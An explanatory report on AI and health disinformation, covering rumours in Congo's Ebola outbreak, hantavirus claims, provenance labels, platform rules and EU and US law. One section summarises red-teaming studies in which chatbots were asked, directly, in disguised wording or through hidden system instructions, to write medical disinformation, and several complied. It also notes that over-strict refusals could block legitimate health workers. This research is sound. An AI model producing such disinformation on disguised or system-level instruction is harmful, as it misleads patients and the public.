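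People made the best-known false items by ordinary means. A woman who said she was in Congo filmed herself saying there was no Ebola there. Her clip got more than 41,000 likes on X, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Misinformation Stalls DRC Response*. A TikTok video in French claimed that Congo's president had ordered a virologist to create the disease. *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours* (Gounder, 2026) describes a real photograph presented as proof that the outbreak was staged, a chain email recommending baking soda, and a supplement seller who added Ebola to an existing sales pitch.

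These claims got far fewer views than Ebola content in general. Gounder's monitoring found 640 videos about Ebola on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in the first 48 hours, with more than 68 million views. A search for terms such as "ebola conspiracy" and "ebola cure" found 50 videos with 2.6 million views, about 4% as many. The second search would have missed false claims without those words, so the real share was probably higher.

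States did not show much interest either, at least at first. Nehring and Sittig found that Russian outlets mostly praised Russian aid to the region. One outlet linked to Russian military intelligence cautiously promoted the idea that Russia had a vaccine against this virus. Nehring and Sittig warn that Russia could change its approach at any time.

These findings are stronger evidence against the pessimists for widely watched deepfakes than for comments. Fact-checkers would probably have noticed a deepfake of the health minister that millions of people had watched, so its absence from these reports is fairly good evidence that there was none, at least in the first six weeks. But analysts reading thousands of comments could easily miss any that AI had written, since readers in the experiment by Spitale and colleagues could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. Insecurity Insight also excludes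 closed groups, and says that videos of alleged attacks commonly circulate in private WhatsApp groups before they reach X.

Most of the reports describe May and June, when the outbreak had fewer than a tenth of its present cases. Fact-checkers such as Africa Check and Congo's Balobaki Check may also have documented AI-made items that the monitoring reports missed. The reports therefore show at most that AI-made content played no visible part in the early rumours or attacks. It could still have played a small or hidden part, or a larger one later.

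### Rumours that spread by word of mouth

Many of the rumours began offline. Ange Kasongo, founder of Balobaki Check, told Nehring and Sittig that some gold miners said a "ghost coffin" had brought the disease, or that a mine manager had caused it with injections as a sacrifice to the earth. Miners passed on such stories in conversation and on WhatsApp. Kasongo said that misinformation in rural areas starts in community conversations and reaches social media later.

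Public posts are weak evidence of what people near the outbreak believed. In the week to 22 June, 885 of the 1,547 posts about Ebola came from the capital, Kinshasa, more than 1,700 kilometres from the epicentre. Nearly nine in ten were in French, while many people in the east speak Swahili or Nande at home. The fears about burials that reportedly led to the May attacks hardly appeared on social media. In Bunia, researchers from the aid organisation Mercy Corps also heard rumours that blamed the Hema or Nande ethnic groups for spreading Ebola, and these rumours were much less visible online.

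DevelopmentAid argues that rumours in Congo that once travelled on foot between markets and churches now spread in minutes on social media. This may be true of towns with good mobile coverage, and the coffin rumour in Bunia did circulate online as well as in person. But nobody has compared how fast rumours spread in 2018 and in 2026, and faster spread would not show that AI was involved.

Online comments support the sceptics' emphasis on money and politics. Using keywords, Insecurity Insight estimated that between 2% and 6% of comments each week contained a harmful or misleading claim about Ebola. This is a minimum, because keywords miss sarcasm and hints. Insecurity Insight's *Ebola, a Disease Created by White People* (2026) found that such claims made up about 30% of comments under posts that announced funding or case numbers, but less than 4% under posts about an American travel ban. In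 mid-June, the most common of these claims was that the epidemic was not real. The most persistent, which had appeared every week since May, was that officials and aid groups were using the epidemic to collect money, an idea known as "Ebola business".

Shortly before Congo's men's football team played in the World Cup in the United States, the American embassy stopped processing visas because of the outbreak. Some commenters concluded that Americans had invented Ebola to keep the Congolese out. Opposition politicians used the tournament to accuse the government of neglect, which Insecurity Insight counts as legitimate political speech. In one week, a single statement by opposition leader Martin Fayulu drew more than a quarter of the comments that Insecurity Insight's analysts collected.

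One account that resembles what pessimists fear belonged to a self-described blogger in eastern Congo with about 100 followers, who combined foreign stories about COVID-19 and Ukrainian laboratories with claims that Western countries wanted Congo's minerals. Its reach was negligible, but Insecurity Insight thinks the danger is that a more popular account could copy its posts. AI would make it easier to adapt foreign stories in this way, but the blogger was already producing many such posts and lacked an audience for them.

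### The hantavirus ship

In a smaller outbreak in May, passengers on the Dutch cruise ship MV Hondius caught a hantavirus, one of a group of viruses that people usually catch from rodents, and health workers evacuated the ship in Tenerife. False claims spread quickly online, including that the outbreak was a hoax designed to influence American elections and that hantavirus was a side effect of COVID-19 vaccines. These claims had millions of views, according to the New York Times' *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is Resurrecting Covid-Era Misinformation Tactics*, but view counts don't measure the claims' effect.

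Many of the claims were old ones applied to a new disease, judging by the title of EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), a brief from a European network of fact-checkers. EDMO Ireland's *Weekly Fact-Checking Round-Up* (2026) describes accounts that made money from the fear even though health experts considered the wider risk low. Others blamed Israel or drug companies, according to Euronews' *Staged claims and Israeli hoaxes* (2026). The photograph in Gounder's example, which supposedly proved that Ebola was staged, also seems to show the evacuation of the ship.

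There were more signs of an organised campaign around hantavirus than in Congo. Channels linked to a Russian operation called Matryoshka circulated forged Western newspaper front pages reporting a widespread hantavirus outbreak in France. Nehring and Sittig do not say whether the forgers used AI. Experts told the New York Times that AI tools had made it easier to spread false messages, but their judgement does not show how many items were made with AI.

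Few of the millions of social media users who saw the hantavirus claims had to do anything about the disease, because health workers needed cooperation only from the passengers, crew and their contacts. In eastern Congo, a rumour that reached a few dozen mourners could stop a burial. View counts would therefore wrongly suggest that the hantavirus claims did more harm. Their main danger may come later, if they make people more likely to distrust advice in an epidemic that does require their help.

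### Radio, survivors and local leaders

People in eastern Congo answered the rumours mainly through radio and conversation. In Bunia, the station Radio Télévision Mont Bleu started a daily 45-minute programme in which health specialists gave updates and listeners phoned in with questions. Insecurity Insight studied 508 clips about Ebola that six stations broadcast between 15 and 22 June. In these clips, presenters and guests repeated false claims only to correct them. One survivor recalled once believing that Ebola did not exist, and one programme explained why families should not open coffins.

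Radio can reach people in their own languages, even if they have no smartphone. The Congolese government's online campaign against mistrust, launched in June, was less likely to reach people who heard rumours from neighbours. But radio broadcasters did not always answer listeners' questions. They rarely explained how a patient could recover without a cure. They described safe burials as a matter of hygiene and said little about the grief of families who could not wash or touch their dead relatives. Listeners also wanted to know about money and unpaid staff, but presenters could not answer those questions without information from the government.

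Other advice was about who should speak. Basile Rambaud, who runs Mercy Corps' emergency programmes in Congo, told Kabumba and Adetayo that trying to impose outsiders' ideas on a community would fail. Mercy Corps' researchers recommended that leaders from different ethnic groups deliver health messages together, so that nobody could link the disease to one group. WHO also asked responders to involve religious leaders and traditional healers in finding cases.

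There are some signs that this work helped. In June, radio news items described people in Mongbwalu and Mambasa who began to seek care voluntarily after resisting health teams for weeks. But the stations were also campaigning for cooperation, so they had a reason to report success. In the same week, attackers struck Ebola facilities or workers elsewhere in the region. Contact tracing improved between June and the autumn, but health workers had also had more time to organise. Nobody appears to have compared areas that had a radio programme or a joint visit by local leaders with similar areas that had neither.

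These accounts of the local response do not mention a chatbot, so the hope that AI can help the public response has not yet been tested in this epidemic. A chatbot could have explained recovery to someone who was afraid to ask a nurse, if it worked well in Swahili or Nande and the person had a phone connection. But it could not have paid the nurses or given a family its relative's body.

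## Model safeguards, labels, platform rules and laws

A company can train its chatbot to refuse a propagandist's request. If the propagandist gets the material anyway, a platform can label it or limit its spread, and a government can punish people who hide where it came from. These defences could reduce the AI-generated content on platforms that pessimists mostly fear, but they would not have stopped a rumour passing between gold miners in Ituri.

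### Requests that chatbots refuse

*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (2024), by Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, tested whether five assistants would write blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. In September 2023, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and a chatbot running Meta's Llama 2 wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested, with invented references and testimonials. Bard wrote 37 of them in 23 minutes. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot refused every request, but 12 weeks later only Claude still did. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran GPT-4, so refusals depended on how the company had set up its product as well as on the model. The researchers reported the problem to the developers and got no answer.

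Members of the same group ran a larger test in November 2025, reported in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026). They sent six assistants 90 requests each on six false claims, including a link between vaccines and autism. For each assistant, 30 requests were direct and 60 were worded to disguise their purpose.

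| Assistant (model) | Direct requests that produced disinformation, of 30 | Disguised requests that did, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

Two widely used assistants refused every request, so a popular product can have strong safeguards. But Gemini would have looked completely safe in a test that used only direct requests. Copilot, which had refused all such requests in September 2023, now fulfilled almost half of them, so a newer model is not always safer. All the requests were in English and concerned claims that scientists refuted long ago. A model would find it harder to recognise a false rumour in Swahili about a week-old outbreak.

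A propagandist whom ChatGPT turns away can open another assistant. Refusal does more good when the person giving the instructions is not the person reading the answers. Companies let outside developers build chatbots on their models and give them standing instructions that users never see. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used such instructions to tell five models to answer health questions falsely. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 8 of 20 answers. A parent who found such a chatbot on a website that looked like a clinic's would have no reason to suspect it.

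The team also found chatbots in OpenAI's public store of customised versions of ChatGPT that were already giving health disinformation, according to the University of South Australia (2025). Natansh Modi, who worked on both studies, thinks the partial resistance of some models proves that effective safeguards are achievable. But safeguards that make a model refuse too readily would also block a health worker who wanted sample rumours for training staff.

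### Models that anyone can download

Refusals work only while a company controls the model. Anyone can download models such as Meta's Llama or those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run them on their own computers and train them further. The developer cannot see the requests or ban the user, and improving the next version does not change the copies people already have.

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two DeepSeek models produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, refused only 15 of 50 requests. Downloadable models such as these therefore added little to what a propagandist could already get from a commercial assistant. They matter more now that some assistants refuse consistently, because a propagandist who is refused can use a downloadable model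 instead.

A skilled group would lose little by switching from a commercial assistant to a freely available model, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small one at least as persuasive as a commercial model. But commercial assistants are easier to use, and the Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught had used ChatGPT. Company safeguards are probably most effective against people like these operators and against supplement sellers who want quick results.

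### Records of a file's origin

Software can mark a picture or video as AI-made when it creates the file. One method attaches a record of the tool, the editing history and sometimes the author, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. Many companies use the C2PA standard for this. The record is separate from the pixels, so a screenshot does not copy it. Another method, watermarking, changes the pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see. A watermark can survive a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy it.

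These marks help viewers only if platforms read them. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 September 2026 with 17 realistic images and videos made with ten AI tools, 15 of which carried a detectable mark. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and a day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled the largest share (14 of 17) and X the smallest (7 of 17). When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Files reposted elsewhere would therefore usually lack most of the information about their origin.

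The researchers also collected real posts, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of them by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, counting any realistic fake scene as one, and only 14 had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in their full sample, which also included posts found through AI-related search terms, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers probably missed the most skilful fakes, since a few posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI carried an AI label. None of the searches was specifically about disease.

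Platforms are improving, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found more automatic labels than earlier audits had. But someone who wants to deceive can remove the marks or use a tool that adds none. Origin records may be more useful to honest people. A camera that signs its footage could help a hospital prove that a video of a crowded ward is genuine, and so weaken the liar's dividend. However, viewers might then distrust genuine footage from a nurse whose old phone cannot sign it.

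### What AI labels do to belief

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge whether illustrated news posts were true. Only some participants saw AI labels. Participants rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. If labels had the same effect on the deepfakes in the platform audit, a third of which were labelled, about 9 fewer viewers in every 1,000 would believe them than if none were labelled.

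The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. The second effect would have helped whoever presented a real photograph as proof that the Ebola outbreak was staged. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

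The wording of a label affects whether people believe and share misleading content. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans across two experiments. In one experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. "Manipulated" also reduced people's willingness to share the post, while "AI-generated" hardly changed it. But a platform can apply "AI-generated" just by reading marks in the file that identify it as AI-made, whereas before applying "manipulated" it should also judge whether the content misleads.

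Labels do even less against a good argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points out of 100, whether the label attributed them to an AI or a human expert, or there was no label. The policies were unfamiliar, as a new vaccine would be, but unlike in a disinformation campaign, the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, and they described the AI as an expert. Deepfake videos can also influence viewers despite a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) that a fake confession still affected viewers who had learned beforehand that it was a deepfake.

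Health agencies could be at a disadvantage if they label their AI-made material and propagandists do not. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that such labels made people doubt headlines even when they were true or written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely. Studies by Ji and Zhang, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. But in the trial reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, young people rated AI-made anti-vaping advertisements about equally effective whatever the label.

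### Fact-checkers and user-written notes

If AI labels alone do little, someone has to judge whether a post is true. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) found that warnings from professional fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The warnings also worked among people with little trust in fact-checkers, though the effects were smaller.

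Some large platforms have cut back professional fact-checking or their rules against COVID-19 misinformation. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes on posts instead, as X already did. Facebook had reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but Meta said it would not do this to posts with notes. X stopped enforcing its rules against COVID-19 misinformation in 2022, and YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024.

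On X, volunteers propose notes and rate each other's. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful, so one political side cannot easily control the system. Most proposed notes never appear. In a research letter in JAMA, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 that did, all about COVID-19 vaccines, and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate.

Notes tend to arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that a post got 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared on it, but only about 12% fewer over its whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. A false report of a child's death after vaccination could reach most of its audience before any correction. AI could shorten the delay by drafting notes, but people who usually disagree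 would still have to approve them. Neither notes nor fact-checks reach the private WhatsApp groups where many of the Ebola videos first circulated.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram required creators to label realistic AI-made content, although Instagram's rule did not cover still images. X offered an optional label and prohibited some deceptive media. Google and Meta introduced rules in 2023 and 2024 that require advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content in political advertisements, while TikTok does not accept paid political advertising. An advertisement in which an invented doctor sells vitamin drops for measles is not political, so stopping it depends on how well a platform enforces its rules on fraud and health products.

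### European law

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies providing generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output and make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as public health, unless a qualified person has reviewed its substance or an editor takes responsibility for it. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

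If a supplement company tried to attract customers with a deepfake of a health minister withdrawing the measles vaccine, the EU AI Act would require it to label the video. This would apply even to a company outside the EU if it expected Europeans to see the video. A teenager who made and posted the same video for amusement would not have to label it, because the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the Act exempt deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. A foreign intelligence service would not be exempt, but it is unlikely to comply.

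AI swarms posing as parents would also break the rules, since providers must design AI agents to disclose what they are and for whom they act. The guidelines do not apply these duties to someone who publishes only a downloadable model rather than a complete AI system. The Act also does not require platforms to keep the marks on files that users upload, though the Commission encourages them to do so.

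Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to public health. The law suggests labelling deepfakes as one measure but does not make it a fixed requirement. In a crisis that seriously threatens public health, the European Commission can also require these platforms to act for up to three months, with one possible extension.

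Since October 2025 another EU regulation has required political advertisements to show their sponsor and the amount paid, and has restricted the use of personal data to target them. It covers paid attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so it could apply to a paid campaign against a vaccine mandate. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta's ban includes advertising on "social issues", which may also make it harder for charities to campaign for vaccination.

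### American law and the Pandemic Agreement

The United States has no federal law requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied regardless of the technology. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that year that automated calls with AI-made voices need the recipient's consent. Thirty states require disclaimers on at least some AI-made political advertisements, but most of the AI-made midterm advertisements that researchers identified had no disclaimer.

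State laws on political deepfakes protect candidates and elections, so they usually do not cover a fake paediatrician. Prosecutors and regulators can use older laws against fraud and unapproved medicines, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it warned Infowars about its silver products. The constitutional protection of free speech also limits what states can ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on those grounds.

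The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It commits countries to improving the public's understanding of pandemics and access to accurate, timely information, and to studying what strengthens or weakens trust in health institutions. It does not require countries to remove false claims, does not directly address the use of chatbots for propaganda, and denies WHO any power to dictate national laws. It takes effect only after countries have agreed on an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and 60 of them have ratified the treaty.

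### The free-speech objection

Laws against false health claims require someone to decide what is false, and in the first weeks of an epidemic nobody may know. A rule that punished every inaccurate statement would also suppress some useful warnings. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues that patients had SARS, and the police reprimanded him for making false comments. He was literally wrong, since the disease was a new one caused by a related virus, but his warning could have saved lives.

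Honest moderators can make similar mistakes. Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, when American officials were taking a possible laboratory origin more seriously. In 2022 California passed a law allowing the state to discipline doctors who gave patients COVID-19 advice that contradicted the scientific consensus. A federal judge blocked it as too vague, because the consensus was often unclear, and the state later repealed it.

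Governments also have reasons to suppress criticism that is true. In March 2020 Hungary introduced prison sentences of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hindered its response to the epidemic. People in eastern Congo had good reason to complain about sexual exploitation and the failure to pay health workers, and both could feed the rumour that Ebola was a money-making scheme. An official who could remove the rumour would be tempted to remove the complaints too. Officials can also make false claims themselves. If American law had let the CDC decide what was true, platforms might now have to remove the accurate statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

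Censorship would also miss much of the harm. The stories on Facebook that did most to reduce vaccination intentions were misleading but not false, such as the Chicago Tribune's report of a doctor who died after his injection. A law broad enough to remove them would stop newspapers from reporting possible side effects, some of which turn out to be real. People who learned that officials had hidden such reports would have more reason to distrust the officials.

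Supporters of regulation can reply that speech is not free in any useful sense if one operator can impersonate a whole community, and that many rules do not involve judging opinions. A seller who uses a real doctor's face without permission commits a kind of fraud, whatever the advertisement claims. Platforms can remove a network of fake parents because its accounts are fake, and leave real parents free to make the same argument. Rules about impersonation and concealment cover much of what AI adds to disinformation, and they pose less danger to honest critics.

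These rules can also harm people who aren't spreading disinformation. An origin record that includes the author's name could expose a nurse who leaks footage of neglected patients, and a ban on anonymous accounts would endanger people living under repressive governments. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for health disinformation must also decide which criticisms of health agencies to allow, and it usually doesn't explain these choices publicly.

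A government that still wants emergency powers over false claims can limit the damage by setting an expiry date for those powers and letting courts review each decision. It could also publish its removal requests to platforms within days, so that journalists could check whether each request concerned a dangerous rumour or an embarrassing fact.
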